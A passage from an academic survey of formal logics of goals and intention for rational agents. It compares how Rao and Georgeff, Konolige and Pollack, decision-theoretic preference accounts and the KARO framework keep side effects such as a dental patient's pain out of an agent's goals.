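This removes a problem with Cohen and Levesque's definition, under which a commitment today could depend on future facts, such as whether the patient would see a leaflet tomorrow. The difficulty behind Singh's example of Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest remains. Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent eventually drops every intention. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it comes to believe that it has succeeded, so for each intention, it will eventually believe that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff concede that this theorem holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. Their improved version covers an agent that does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about what its actions will achieve.

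### What stays closed

GOAL is still a normal operator. Rao and Georgeff adopt consistency and closure under implication as axioms, and they accept the rule that every valid sentence is a goal. They acknowledge that their logic, like most possible-worlds formalisms, suffers from logical omniscience. All seven of van Linder and colleagues' principles therefore hold for GOAL, as they did for Cohen and Levesque's operator. None of the seven mentions belief, so comparing the two operators on these principles does not reveal the improvement from separating goals from beliefs.

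The patient can avoid having pain as a goal only because "fillings hurt" is one of her beliefs rather than a law of the model. Suppose a programmer describes the domain by rules that hold at every world, a common way to encode background knowledge, and includes "fillings hurt" among them. The painless tree G2 then no longer exists, and pain is a goal again. If the programmer instead enters the sentence as one of the agent's beliefs, pain need not be a goal. The patient's aims are the same in both programs, so a definition of goals should assign her the same goals in both.

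Omniscience can also make the theory's axioms contradict each other. INTEND is normal too, so an agent intends every tautology at every moment. But the theory also assumes that an agent eventually drops every intention, which is a contradiction if the assumption applies to all formulas. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could restrict the assumption to formulas about actions, to allow for agents that want to keep something true permanently. The restriction would also remove the contradiction, as long as no tautology counts as a formula about an action.

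### The asymmetry thesis

Strong realism has another problem with goals the agent is unsure of achieving. Bratman defended what he called the asymmetry thesis, that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing one will not do it, but can be rational to intend to do something without believing one will. His example is someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but is so absent-minded that he has no settled view about whether he will remember.

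In their 1991 paper on the thesis, Rao and Georgeff argued that how a logic represents the thesis determines whether it can also deal with side effects. They found that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis faithfully, though it has trouble with side effects. Rao and Georgeff's own logic solves the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis.

The two realism constraints explain this trade-off. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, some belief world is a goal world, so an agent cannot believe that its goal will fail. Other belief worlds may lie outside the goal worlds, so the agent need not believe that its goal will succeed. The constraint therefore secures both halves of the thesis, but it also causes the side-effect problem.

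Strong realism allows goal worlds outside the agent's beliefs, so believed side effects need not become goals, but its condition on the belief worlds is too strict. Suppose the patient doesn't know whether her tooth is too decayed to fill. In one of her belief worlds the dentist can fill it, and in another no path leads to a filling. Strong realism requires a goal world inside each belief world, and a goal world inside the second contains no filling, so the filling cannot be her goal. Similarly, Bratman's shopper can have the goal of stopping at the bookshop if he is certain that he could stop there, but not if he thinks it may have closed down.

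In slides for a course on agents, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) list the two requirements separately. Agents believe there is some way to bring about their intentions, and they do not believe they will fail. The patient with the decayed tooth meets the second requirement but not the first, yet her going to the dentist to find out does not seem irrational.

Rao and Georgeff proposed combining the ideas behind the two logics, for both time-lines and trees. The natural combination, which became known as weak realism, requires only that some goal world lie within some belief world. The first dentist example already satisfies this requirement, because the goal arrows lead to worlds 1 and 2, the belief arrows lead to worlds 1, 3 and 4, and both sets include world 1. The patient does not believe that the filling will fail to happen, because it happens at world 1, but she does not believe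 that it will happen either, because it does not happen at worlds 3 and 4. Pain is not a goal, because there is no pain at world 2.

Weak realism also fits Bratman's requirement for a rational agent. As Meyer and colleagues report his view, it should be possible, other things being equal, for a person to do everything he intends in a world where his beliefs are true. In a world that is both a goal world and a belief world, all the agent's goals are met and all its beliefs are true. Of the three constraints, weak realism seems the best account of how goals and beliefs should fit together. But because GOAL remains a normal operator, the agent still has every tautology and every logical consequence of its goals as a goal.

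### Minimal models

To weaken GOAL itself, one has to change the truth condition or the worlds. Rao and Georgeff mention one such change without adopting it. Brian Chellas's textbook *Modal Logic* (1980) describes minimal models, which replace the arrows from a world with a list of sets of worlds. The truth condition becomes:

Gφ is true at a world if and only if the set of all worlds where φ is true is on that world's list.

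In the four-dot picture, the tooth is filled at worlds 1 and 2, so the filling corresponds to the set {1, 2}. Pain corresponds to {1, 3}. If the patient's list contains only {1, 2}, the filling is a goal and pain is not. If the moon is made of cheese at some world without a filling, "the tooth is filled or the moon is made of cheese" corresponds to a larger set than {1, 2}. That set is not on the list, so the disjunction is not a goal. Tautologies are not goals either, because they correspond to the set of all worlds, which is not on the list.

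Of the seven principles, only LO4, the replacement of equivalents, holds in every minimal model. It holds because equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds and so correspond to the same set. A theorist can bring back most of the others one at a time by adding conditions on the list. For example, goals combine if the list includes the overlap of any two of its sets, and they are consistent if it never includes both a set and its complement.

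This flexibility helps with conflicting wishes, which van Linder and colleagues' normal operator handled badly. A patient who wants the filling and wants to avoid it has {1, 2} and {3, 4} on her list, and she need not wish for anything else. The list of the person who likes peanut butter and Camembert has a set for each sandwich, but not the set of worlds where he eats the two together.

Minimal models also block useful inferences. Suppose the patient's goal is to have her tooth filled and be home by six. One would expect being home by six to be one of her goals, and a planning program would normally split the conjunction and work on each part. In a minimal model, it does not follow that she has this goal, because the list can contain the set for the conjunction without the sets for its parts.

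Adding a rule for splitting conjunctions brings back the whole of LO3, closure under valid implication, as weakening to a disjunction did. If φ entails ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ∧ψ. An agent with φ as a goal then has φ∧ψ as a goal by the replacement of equivalents, and has ψ as a goal by splitting. A minimal model can therefore avoid logical side effects only by leaving some conjunctions unsplit.

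The programmer's rule that fillings hurt shows the limits of this protection. The rule removes world 2, so the filling corresponds to {1}, while pain still corresponds to {1, 3} and is therefore not a goal. But "filled and in pain" also corresponds to {1}, so anyone who wants the filling has this conjunction as a goal. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one takes the object of a goal to be. If it is a set of possible outcomes, the conjunction is only a longer description of the goal the patient already had. If it is closer to a sentence or a thought, she has acquired a goal that mentions pain, which the dentist example was meant to rule out.

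### Konolige and Pollack's scenarios

In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993), Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack rejected normal operators for intention altogether. According to them, all other recent formal theories that included intentions and beliefs, such as those of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, had used these operators. Konolige and Pollack argued that giving up normal operators leads to a much simpler model that captures properties of intention earlier work had not addressed.

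Their theory represents an agent's intentions by a collection of scenarios. The scenario for φ is the set of all possible worlds where φ is true. The truth condition is:

The agent intends φ if and only if the scenario for φ is in its collection.

This has the same form as the condition in a minimal model, so LO4 is again the only one of the seven principles that holds without further conditions. To guarantee consistency, one can require all the scenarios in the collection to share at least one world, so that the agent could carry out all its intentions together.

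Under a normal operator, an agent intends whatever is true throughout one set of worlds, including side effects, and other worlds make no difference. A scenario has to match exactly, so the other worlds count too, and an agent can intend something without intending its side effects. At world 3, the patient has a toothache and no treatment, so there is pain without a filling. That world alone makes the scenario for pain different from the scenario for the filling, even if every filling in the model hurts.

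Strategic Bomber can likewise intend the explosion without intending the deaths, even if the children in the school die in every possible world where the factory explodes. The two scenarios still differ because there are other worlds where the children die without the explosion. Under Rao and Georgeff's operator, he would intend both, because no intention world could contain the explosion without the deaths. Konolige and Pollack therefore get the right answer for necessary side effects as well as believed ones, as long as the effect could also come about in some other way.

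The theory gives the wrong answer when a goal and its side effect cannot occur separately. Suppose every filling produced a certain kind of ache and nothing else did. The filling and the ache would then have the same scenario, so under the theory the patient would intend both or neither. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals had the same problem when a goal and its side effect were logically equivalent.

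### Impossible worlds

Replacement of equivalents holds whenever the object of a goal is a set of ordinary possible worlds. Veikko Rantala's semantics removes it by adding impossible worlds, where the truth of a complex sentence need not depend on the truth of its parts, as it does at ordinary worlds. The model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately at an impossible world, so f∧p may be true there while p is false. Lawrence Cavedon, Lin Padgham, Anand Rao and Liz Sonenberg brought these worlds into the logic of belief, desire and intention in *Revisiting Rationality for Agents with Intentions* (1995).

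The truth condition looks almost the same as at the start:

Gφ is true at an ordinary world if and only if φ is true at every accessible world, whether ordinary or impossible.

A sentence is valid if it is true at all ordinary worlds. A valid sentence may therefore be false at an accessible impossible world, in which case it is not a goal. For example, if we add to the four dots a fifth, impossible world where f is true and every other sentence is false, the patient's goal arrows might lead to worlds 1 and 5. She then has the filling as a goal, since f is true at both, but she has no other goals, not even f∧f. Even if the rule that fillings hurt removes world 2, her goals stay the same, because world 5 is not subject to rules.

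With no restriction on the impossible worlds, none of the seven principles holds in general. Requiring at least one goal world to be ordinary restores consistency, since φ and ¬φ cannot both be true there. This condition is stronger than LO7 because all the agent's goals are true at that ordinary world, so they must be achievable together. Someone with three separate goals, to eat peanut butter, to eat Camembert and not to eat both, therefore violates the condition, although no two of his goals contradict each other.

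The table compares the operators on the seven principles. "No" means that the truth condition alone does not guarantee the principle.

| Principle | Rao and Georgeff's GOAL | Minimal models and scenarios | Impossible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LO1, closure under implication | Yes | No | No |
| LO2, tautologies as goals | Yes | No | No |
| LO3, closure under valid implication | Yes | No | No |
| LO4, replacement of equivalents | Yes | Yes | No |
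| LO5, combining | Yes | No | No |
| LO6, weakening to a disjunction | Yes | No | No |
| LO7, consistency | Yes | Only if no set and its complement are both listed | Only if some goal world is ordinary |

The obvious objection to impossible worlds is that they can reproduce any set of goals. For any list of sentences, if the agent's only goal world is an impossible one where exactly those sentences are true, then the agent has exactly those sentences as goals. The semantics fits the dental patient, but it would fit a patient with any other goals equally well, so it does not explain why pain is missing from her goals.

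The extra freedom has one advantage over minimal models. A theorist can require conjunction to behave normally even at impossible worlds, so that φ∧ψ is true there exactly when φ and ψ both are. Goals then combine and split as a planner would want. Splitting no longer brings back closure under valid implication, because the argument for closure also needed the replacement of equivalents, which can fail here. If a patient's goal is to have her tooth filled and be home by six, then being home by six is also her goal, but pain need not be, even if it is a law of the model that fillings hurt.

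## Goals as preferences between outcomes, 1991 to 2002

Impossible worlds can keep pain out of the dental patient's goals, but they do not explain why pain is not one of her goals. An obvious explanation is that she would be better off without it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, represents such facts by ranking the possible outcomes of an agent's actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

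Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, got the idea of defining goals by such a ranking from their work on planning programs, which search for actions that achieve a given goal. In these programs, a goal only divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it provides no basis for choosing between two plans that both succeed, or among plans that all fail. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The bananas may be few or rotten, and the monkey may slip on a peel along the way, so some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without. Judged only by its goal, a monkey that ignored these possibilities would not be irrational.

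In the dentist example, the patient's only dentist has run out of anaesthetic, and her tooth does not hurt if she leaves it alone. Two of the four outcomes are therefore feasible.

| World | Outcome | Utility | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filling with pain | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Filling without pain | 10 | No |
| 3 | Pain without a filling | 0 | No |
| 4 | Neither | 2 | Yes |

As before, f stands for "the tooth is filled" and p for "the patient feels pain".

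The simplest way to derive goals from the table is to call φ a goal if every outcome where φ is true is at least as good as every outcome where it is false. By this definition, the filling is a goal but pain is not. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that the definition causes problems when an agent has several goals. Suppose the patient also has the goal of being home by six. An outcome where she gets the filling but is late must be at least as good as one where she is home by six without the filling, because the filling is a goal. The reverse must also hold, because being home by six is a goal. She is therefore indifferent between the two outcomes. In general, an agent with ten independent goals would be just as content to achieve one of them as nine.

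### Other things being equal

Wellman and Doyle's solution was to compare outcomes ceteris paribus, which means "other things being equal". Their definition amounts to this:

φ is a goal if and only if, whenever two outcomes differ in whether φ is true and agree in every other respect, the outcome where φ is true is at least as good as the other.

If the outcome where φ is true is also better in at least one of these pairs, φ is a strict goal.

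With pain held fixed, a filling raises the patient's utility from 0 to 6 if there is pain and from 2 to 10 if there is none, so the filling is a strict goal. With the filling held fixed, pain lowers her utility from 10 to 6 if the tooth is filled and from 2 to 0 if it is not, so pain is not a goal and avoiding it is a strict goal. The patient's certainty that a filling will hurt makes no difference, because the definition compares outcomes whether or not she believes they can happen.

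The patient can choose only between a painful filling and no treatment, and her goals alone do not rank these outcomes because each satisfies one goal. A painless filling would satisfy both goals, and untreated pain would satisfy neither. Wellman and Doyle accept that such cases require further information about how strongly the agent prefers each goal. They also point out that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility. If the patient stays at home, she achieves her goal of avoiding pain, but her utility is 2 when it could have been 6. Wellman and Doyle say their definition covers only what an agent finds desirable, and they refer readers to Cohen and Levesque for an analysis of commitment.

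The definition also requires the preference to hold in all circumstances. Wellman and Doyle describe someone who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather, so neither wearing it nor going without it is a goal. Similarly, the man who likes peanut butter and likes Camembert, but not together, has neither sandwich as a goal, because each makes his lunch worse if he is already eating the other. The definition avoids the false conclusion that he wants both together, but only because it implies that he wants neither. Wellman and Doyle suggest either attaching a condition to the goal, such as "a raincoat, given that it is raining", or replacing it with a more basic goal, such as being dry.

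### Truth in the best outcomes

In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, Boutilier (1994) makes preferences conditional from the start. His logic ranks possible worlds from most to least preferred and has a connective for "ideally B, given A", which is true when B holds at all the most preferred worlds where A holds. A person may prefer coffee in general, tea if the coffee urn is empty and a new pot will take time, and coffee despite the wait if it is also late at night. These preferences are consistent because each concerns the most preferred worlds in a different set.

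If all four outcomes in the table are available, the best is the painless filling, so the patient ideally has a filling and no pain. But Boutilier derives ideal goals from the circumstances the agent has to take as fixed. For this patient, these include the lack of anaesthetic. The definition that results is:

φ is a goal if and only if φ is true in every best feasible outcome.

The best feasible outcome is the painful filling, which has utility 6, compared with 2 for no treatment. Both f and p are true in that outcome, so pain is a goal.

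This operator has the same structure as the normal operators of the earlier theories, with arrows to the best feasible worlds. Boutilier lists closure under consequence, combining and the replacement of equivalents among the theorems of his logic. These are reasonable because he takes "B is ideal" to mean that if B turns out false, the agent ends up in a less than ideal situation. In this sense pain is ideal, because if the patient feels none, she has missed her filling. Boutilier adds that bringing about B is usually not enough to reach a best outcome, since other preferences may matter too. His connective therefore describes what the best outcomes have in common, which is useful for planning but differs from what the agent is aiming at.

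*Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (Souza, Moreira and Vieira, 2019) still uses this definition. A goal is whatever is true in all the most desirable worlds consistent with the agent's knowledge. To intend a goal, the agent must also not believe that the goal is already true, and must have adopted a plan that it believes it can carry out and that will bring the goal about. An agent can still intend pain under these conditions. If the programmer lists both the filling and the pain as effects of the plan "go to the dentist", an agent that adopts the plan intends both.

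### Higher expected utility

A third definition uses probabilities. The expected utility of a sentence is the average utility of the outcomes where it is true, weighted by how likely each is. Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* measures the desirability of a proposition in this way. In the same decade as the other definitions, Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a decision-theoretic account of statements such as "You ought to do A, if C". A simple definition of goals in terms of expected utility is:

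φ is a goal if and only if expected utility is higher given φ than given ¬φ.

With only two feasible outcomes, the probabilities do not matter as long as both are above zero. If the patient feels pain, she has had the filling and her utility is 6. If she feels none, she has stayed at home and her utility is 2, so pain is a goal. Under this definition, φ is a goal if learning φ would be good news, and the patient would welcome the news that she will be in pain this afternoon because it means that her tooth will be filled.

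The result does not depend on complete certainty. Let the patient be as likely as not to get the filling, and let q be the probability of pain if she does. To keep the example symmetrical, let q also be the probability that she feels no pain if she does not get it. Then:

- Given pain, expected utility is 6q.
- Given no pain, expected utility is 10(1−q) + 2q, which is 10 − 8q.

Pain is a goal when 6q is greater than 10 − 8q, which means q must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, 6q is 5.4 and 10 − 8q is 2.8. If the patient hears of a dentist who can usually prevent pain, q may fall below the threshold. Pain would then stop being a goal, even though her feelings about it have not changed.

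### What the comparison holds fixed

All these calculations use the same utilities. The first definition compares a painful filling with a painless one, so the pain lowers utility. The other two compare a painful filling with no treatment, so they attribute the filling's value to the pain. Deriving goals from utility therefore does not by itself prevent side effects from counting as goals, because the result depends on what the comparison holds fixed.

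Even the ceteris paribus definition gives poor results if it is applied only to feasible outcomes. Doyle and colleagues recommend a restriction like this on practical grounds, since a planner should not have to rank situations that its knowledge rules out. But if the only outcomes left are a painful filling and no treatment, they differ in both the filling and the pain, so no two outcomes differ in just one of these. The filling, its absence, pain and the absence of pain then all trivially satisfy the condition for a goal. None of them is a strict goal, not even the filling, which is the patient's reason for going to the dentist.

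One could instead describe the two remaining outcomes by pain alone, since whether there is pain determines whether there is a filling. Wellman and Doyle use the term "framing" for a way of describing outcomes by a list of attributes, and they allow any framing that gives different outcomes different descriptions. In this framing, the only comparison is between pain, at 6, and no pain, at 2, so pain is a strict goal. The ceteris paribus definition needs the painless filling for the same reason that Rao and Georgeff needed a painless tree that the patient believed impossible.

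Keeping all four outcomes does not remove the difficulty entirely. Wellman and Doyle call a framing exact if every combination of attribute values describes some outcome, and they claim that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in all framings. The patient's table is a counterexample. Describe each outcome by two attributes:

1. Whether there is pain.
2. Whether filling and pain go together, meaning that both occur or neither does.

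This framing is exact, because its four combinations correspond to the four outcomes. Suppose the second attribute is fixed so that filling and pain go together. The patient then compares a painful filling, at 6, with no treatment, at 2, and prefers the outcome with pain. Avoiding pain is therefore not a goal in this framing, although it was a strict goal when the second attribute was the filling.

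The utilities don't determine which of the two framings to use. Most people would say that the filling is a natural thing to hold fixed and that "going together" is artificial, but this judgement isn't based on the ranking. Doyle and colleagues narrow the choice by describing outcomes in the basic sentences of a given language, although someone still has to choose those sentences.

Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2002), in *Utilitarian Desires*, go in the opposite direction, from desires to utilities. They define a desire by the utility an agent gains when it is fulfilled and loses when it is violated, and they add up these gains and losses to construct a preference relation. The patient's utilities can be built up in a similar way from a starting value of 2. A filling adds 8, pain subtracts 2, and pain during a filling subtracts another 2. A painful filling therefore has a utility of 2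 + 8 − 2 − 2 = 6, and the sums for the other three outcomes also match the patient's utilities.

The last item is necessary because a filling is worth 8 points to her without pain but only 6 with it. Wellman and Doyle had objected for this kind of reason to giving each goal a constant amount of utility. They said it assumes far more regularity than people intend when they state a goal.

Listing gains and losses shows that pain is a loss to the patient, even though her best feasible outcome includes it. But the list cannot be worked out from the utilities of the feasible outcomes alone. A patient who gains 4 from pain and does not care about her teeth could also have utilities of 6 and 2. To tell the two patients apart, we need to know how each would rank a painless filling, or what each desires.

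None of these definitions separates side effects from means. Suppose the patient has to telephone for an appointment and finds this slightly tedious. With the filling held fixed, she would rather not make the call, so the call is not a goal under the ceteris paribus definition. Under the other two definitions, both the call and the pain are goals. Separating means from side effects requires a causal test of intention.

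### Weakening a goal to a disjunction

For the patient, weakening would turn the goal of a filling into the goal "the tooth is filled or the patient feels pain". This disjunction is false only if she gets no treatment and feels no pain, an outcome with a utility of 2. In Doyle and colleagues' logic, a test of a sentence holds fixed only the basic sentences on which its truth does not depend. The truth of "f or p" depends on both f and p, so the test holds nothing in the table fixed. For the disjunction to be a goal, each of the three outcomes where it is true would have to be at least as good as the one where it is false. Untreated pain has a utility of 0, so the disjunction is not a goal and weakening fails, as it should.

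The table gives the results for each definition. A trivial goal is one that satisfies the definition only because there is nothing to compare.

| Definition | f | p | f or p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus, all four outcomes | Strict goal | Not a goal | Not a goal |
| Ceteris paribus, feasible outcomes only | Trivial goal | Trivial goal | Strict goal |
| True in the best feasible outcome | Goal | Goal | Goal |
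| Higher expected utility if true | Goal | Goal | Goal |

The second row is further evidence against leaving out the infeasible outcomes. The disjunction is a strict goal because filling and pain vary together in its test, so the comparison is between 6 and 2. By the same calculation, "filled and in pain" is a strict goal, although "filled" is not. It is hard to see how anyone could strictly desire a painful filling without strictly desiring a filling.

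Weakening is valid for any definition that requires truth in the best outcomes. For expected utility, its validity depends on the probabilities. Suppose that untreated pain has a probability of 70 per cent and the other three outcomes have 10 per cent each. Expected utility is 8 given a filling and 0.25 without one, so the filling is a goal. Expected utility is about 1.8 given "f or p", because untreated pain is by far the most likely way for the disjunction to be true, and 2 given that the disjunction is false. The disjunction is therefore not a goal. This definition is not closed under entailment, yet it makes pain a goal when a filling is certain to hurt. A definition can thus block logical consequences without blocking believed side effects.

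Framings complicate the result for ceteris paribus goals. Wellman and Doyle prove that if φ is a goal, then "φ or ψ" is a goal in a certain framing that holds ψ fixed. With pain held fixed, "f or p" can change only if there is no pain, and then only because of the filling. The comparison is between 10 and 2, so the disjunction is a goal. This seems harmless if one remembers what the framing holds fixed, but a planning program that stores only the disjunction would lose that information and might try to satisfy the goal by causing pain.

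In a later paper, *A Logical Framework to Represent and Reason about Graded Preferences and Intentions*, Casali, Godo and Sierra give desires degrees between 0 and 1 and treat disjunctions more cautiously. They hold that an agent that desires a disjunction must be ready to accept whichever part it desires less, so the degree of desire for a sentence is the degree of the worst world where the sentence is true. Dividing the patient's utilities by ten gives degrees of 0.6 for the filling, 0 for pain and 0 for the disjunction. Under this rule, weakening a sentence never raises its degree, but desires become very sensitive to remote possibilities. If the model included a world where the patient gets her filling and the surgery then burns down, her desire for the filling could fall to 0.

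Under the ceteris paribus definition, it is also invalid to infer that each part of a conjunctive goal is itself a goal. Doyle and colleagues show this with an abstract ranking, which can be illustrated by drilling a tooth and sealing it. The patient most prefers to have both done, then neither, then sealing alone, then drilling alone. Doing both is a goal because it is the best outcome, but neither drilling nor sealing is a goal by itself, because each makes things worse without the other. A planning program that made each part a subgoal might drill the tooth even if it could not then seal it.

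Combining goals is safer, since Doyle and colleagues prove that if two simple goals have no basic sentences in common, their conjunction is also a goal. For instance, the patient wants a filling and wants no pain, so a painless filling is also a goal, and it is the best of her four outcomes.

### Why equivalent sentences count alike

Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same outcomes, so each of these definitions makes both of them goals or neither. Under the ceteris paribus definition, however, the results could differ if the wording affected what the comparison holds fixed. For example, "filled with pain or filled without pain" might allow pain to vary while "filled" did not. Suppose a painful filling were worth only 1. With pain held fixed, the filling would still be a goal, since 1 is more than 0 and 10 is more than 2. With pain free to vary, it would not be, because a painful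 filling (1) would be worse than no treatment (2).

Doyle and colleagues avoid this by defining what a sentence depends on as the smallest set of basic sentences that settles its truth. For both wordings, that set contains only f. They can then prove that replacing a sentence with an equivalent one does not change desires.

By the same definition, a tautology is trivially a desire, because no outcome makes it false and there is nothing to compare it with. A contradiction is also trivially a desire. Doyle and colleagues doubt whether any reasonable semantics can avoid this. However, neither tautologies nor contradictions are strict desires, so an agent's strict desires do not include the theorems of logic.

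For these authors, the object of a goal is a set of outcomes, so replacing a goal with an equivalent one is correct. Wellman and Doyle define a proposition as such a set. They wanted a standard for checking whether a planning program's operations, such as splitting a goal, produce goals that the agent's preferences support. By that standard, rewriting a goal in an equivalent form should always be safe. If a program pursued "filled" but not "filled with or without pain", its actions would depend on which sentence the user typed, although both describe the same outcomes. This argument is good when applied to a program that carries out someone else's preferences, but weaker for agents that do not know what their acts entail, since they may not recognise that the two sentences are equivalent.

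The same principle explains why the comparison needs infeasible outcomes. In the two feasible outcomes, f and p are either both true (the painful filling) or both false. A definition that considers only where a sentence is true among the feasible outcomes must therefore treat the filling and the pain alike, whatever the utilities. To separate them, someone has to supply preferences about outcomes that the patient does not expect to face, which can be a lot of work. Boutilier notes that eliciting a complete ranking from a user takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, and 20 independent basic sentences give more than a million worlds.

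## Goals as selected, unsatisfied and achievable wishes, 1995 to 1999

Defining goals by preferences requires someone to rank outcomes that the agent never expects to face. Bernd van Linder, Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer, then at Utrecht University, kept pain out of the dental patient's goals without such a ranking. In their framework, KARO, an agent has φ as a goal if it wishes for φ, φ is not yet true, the agent is in a position to make φ true, and it has selected φ. Each agent has a list of the sentences it has selected to pursue, and pain is not a goal of the patient because it is not on her list.

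Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer first published their account in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents* (1996), a paper for a 1995 conference. In that paper, the basic attitude is preference, and a goal is a preference that the agent knows is unfulfilled but possible. The 1997 report by van Linder and colleagues starts from wishes instead and treats selection as an action. The journal article *A Logical Approach to the Dynamics of Commitments* (Meyer, van der Hoek and van Linder, 1999) followed.

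### Why start from wishes

Cohen and Levesque took goals as primitive. Van Linder and colleagues objected that goals, intentions and commitments seem to arise from something more fundamental. They appealed to psychology, citing Aristotle's view that people are basically driven to pursue knowledge and Freud's view that the basic drives are libido and aggression. They argued that an artificial agent built to behave like a human would need human motives too, while a program that assists a user could adopt the user's. They assumed that every agent has a fundamental attitude but did not decide what it is.

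The appeal to psychology is weak, since Aristotle and Freud disagree about what is fundamental and the logic works the same whoever is right. Van Linder and colleagues had a better reason for starting from wishes, which is that an agent has to choose which ones to pursue next. It usually cannot satisfy them all at once, because they conflict or because it lacks the time or money. A theory that starts from goals has no earlier attitude, such as wishes, for the agent to choose from.

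Van Linder and colleagues also disliked Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action as having the persistent goal of having done it. They held that an intention should link the action to some goal that it helps to bring about. A patient who intends to phone the dentist, for example, does not usually want to have phoned for its own sake.

### Awareness sets

The list of chosen sentences adapts a device that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern invented for belief. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, wanted logics suited to humans and machines with limited powers of reasoning. One of their proposals gives the agent, at each world, a set of sentences that it is aware of. Belief then comes in two kinds:

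- The agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true at every world to which a belief arrow leads.
- The agent explicitly believes φ if it implicitly believes φ and φ is in its awareness set.

Explicit belief need not be closed under consequence, because the awareness set can contain φ without containing what φ entails. For example, someone who implicitly believes the axioms of arithmetic also implicitly believes every theorem that follows from them, but explicitly believes only the theorems in their awareness set. In its most general form, the device puts no conditions on the awareness set.

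The same device does not work for goals if "awareness" keeps its ordinary meaning. A person may be unaware of a theorem of arithmetic, but the dental patient is aware of the pain and may have packed a painkiller because of it. The set of sentences she is aware of would therefore include "the patient feels pain" and fail to exclude it from her goals. Whether the pain is a goal depends on whether she has chosen it, which the selection set of 1997 records. Van Linder and colleagues describe this set as acting formally like an awareness set for wishes.

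### The four conditions

KARO calls possible worlds states, and actions lead from one state to another. At a given state, the four conditions are as follows:

1. **Wish.** Wφ is true if φ is true at every state to which a wish arrow leads.
2. **Unsatisfied.** φ is false at the current state.
3. **Implementable.** There is a finite sequence of basic actions that the agent has the ability and the opportunity to perform, and φ is true once it has performed them.
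4. **Selected.** φ is in the agent's selection set at the current state.

Writing Iφ for "φ is implementable" and Cφ for "φ is selected", the definition is:

Goal φ = Wφ ∧ ¬φ ∧ Iφ ∧ Cφ

Ability and opportunity are separate because an agent can have either without the other. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, explain that some limits on action come from the world and others from the agent's design. A patient lacks the opportunity to see a dentist if the surgery is closed, and lacks the ability if she cannot get out of bed. Ability also covers mental powers and moral capacities. An agent is able to perform a sequence of actions only if it is able to perform the first action now and each later one when its turn comes.

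The third condition doesn't require the agent to know which actions would work. Someone standing in front of a locked safe has the ability and opportunity to dial the right numbers, so "the safe is open" is implementable even if she doesn't know them.

A sentence φ enters the selection set when the agent performs the action "select φ". The agent has the opportunity to select anything it wishes for, but it has the ability to select φ only if φ is false and implementable. Van Linder and colleagues compare this restriction to a built-in aversion to choosing what is already true or out of reach. They prove that an agent has the opportunity and the ability to select φ exactly when selecting φ would make it a goal. Selecting φ adds it to the set at the current state and leaves the agent's wishes and the facts of the world unchanged.

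In KARO, a goal is a wish that the agent has selected, that is not yet true, and that the agent can bring about. The definition repeats the last two conditions because KARO admits models whose selection sets contain sentences that are already true or that the agent cannot bring about. Van Linder and colleagues could have excluded these models, but they chose to let such a sentence stay in the set without being a goal.

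They also limited what an agent can wish for. The language for wishes covers facts, knowledge, abilities and the results of actions, so a patient can wish to know whether her tooth is decayed. She cannot wish to have different wishes or to be committed to something, because they found it unclear what such statements would mean.

### The dentist in two states

A model with two states shows how the four conditions work together. At the state "before", the tooth is unfilled and the patient feels no pain, so f and p are both false. At the state "after", the tooth is filled and she feels pain, so both are true. One action, visiting the dentist, leads from "before" to "after", and she has both the ability and the opportunity to perform it. A single wish arrow leads from "before" to "after". The patient always knows which state she is in, and at "before" her selection set contains only f.

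This respects KARO's restrictions on models. A successful basic action must lead to a different state, and among any states that the agent cannot tell apart, at most one may be the result of an action.

The table applies the definition at "before".

| Sentence | Does she wish for it? | Is it false now? | Is it implementable? | Is it selected? | Is it a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
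| p | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| f∧p | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| f∧f | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| f∨p | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| f∨¬f | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Pain meets the first three conditions because the patient is in pain in the only state she wishes for, she is not in pain yet, and a visit to the dentist would cause pain. It fails to be a goal only because it is not in the selection set.

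This case is harder than most of the earlier dentist examples because f and p are true at exactly the same states. Rao and Georgeff's definition would make pain a goal here. Minimal models and Konolige and Pollack's scenarios would treat the filling and the pain alike. KARO can distinguish them because its selection set contains sentences, and "the tooth is filled" and "the patient feels pain" are different sentences.

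A modeller can also keep the patient from wishing for pain by adding a third state, where the tooth is filled without pain, and drawing her only wish arrow to it. She then wishes for the filling and for the absence of pain. The visit still ends in pain, but KARO allows an agent to wish for states that no action reaches. Meyer and colleagues restate the framework in their handbook chapter and place no special conditions on the arrows for desires, their name for wishes. The selection set is needed when the model contains no painless filling, or when the patient's wish arrows do not lead to one.

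### Which principles fail

Van Linder and colleagues claim that of their seven test principles, goals satisfy only LO7, consistency. The two-state model confirms this for LO2 to LO6:

- **LO2, tautologies as goals.** The tautology f∨¬f is true now, so it is not a goal. The same holds for every tautology at every state, which means that tautologies can never be goals.
- **LO3, closure under valid implication.** The filling is a goal and f entails f∨p, but f∨p is not a goal.
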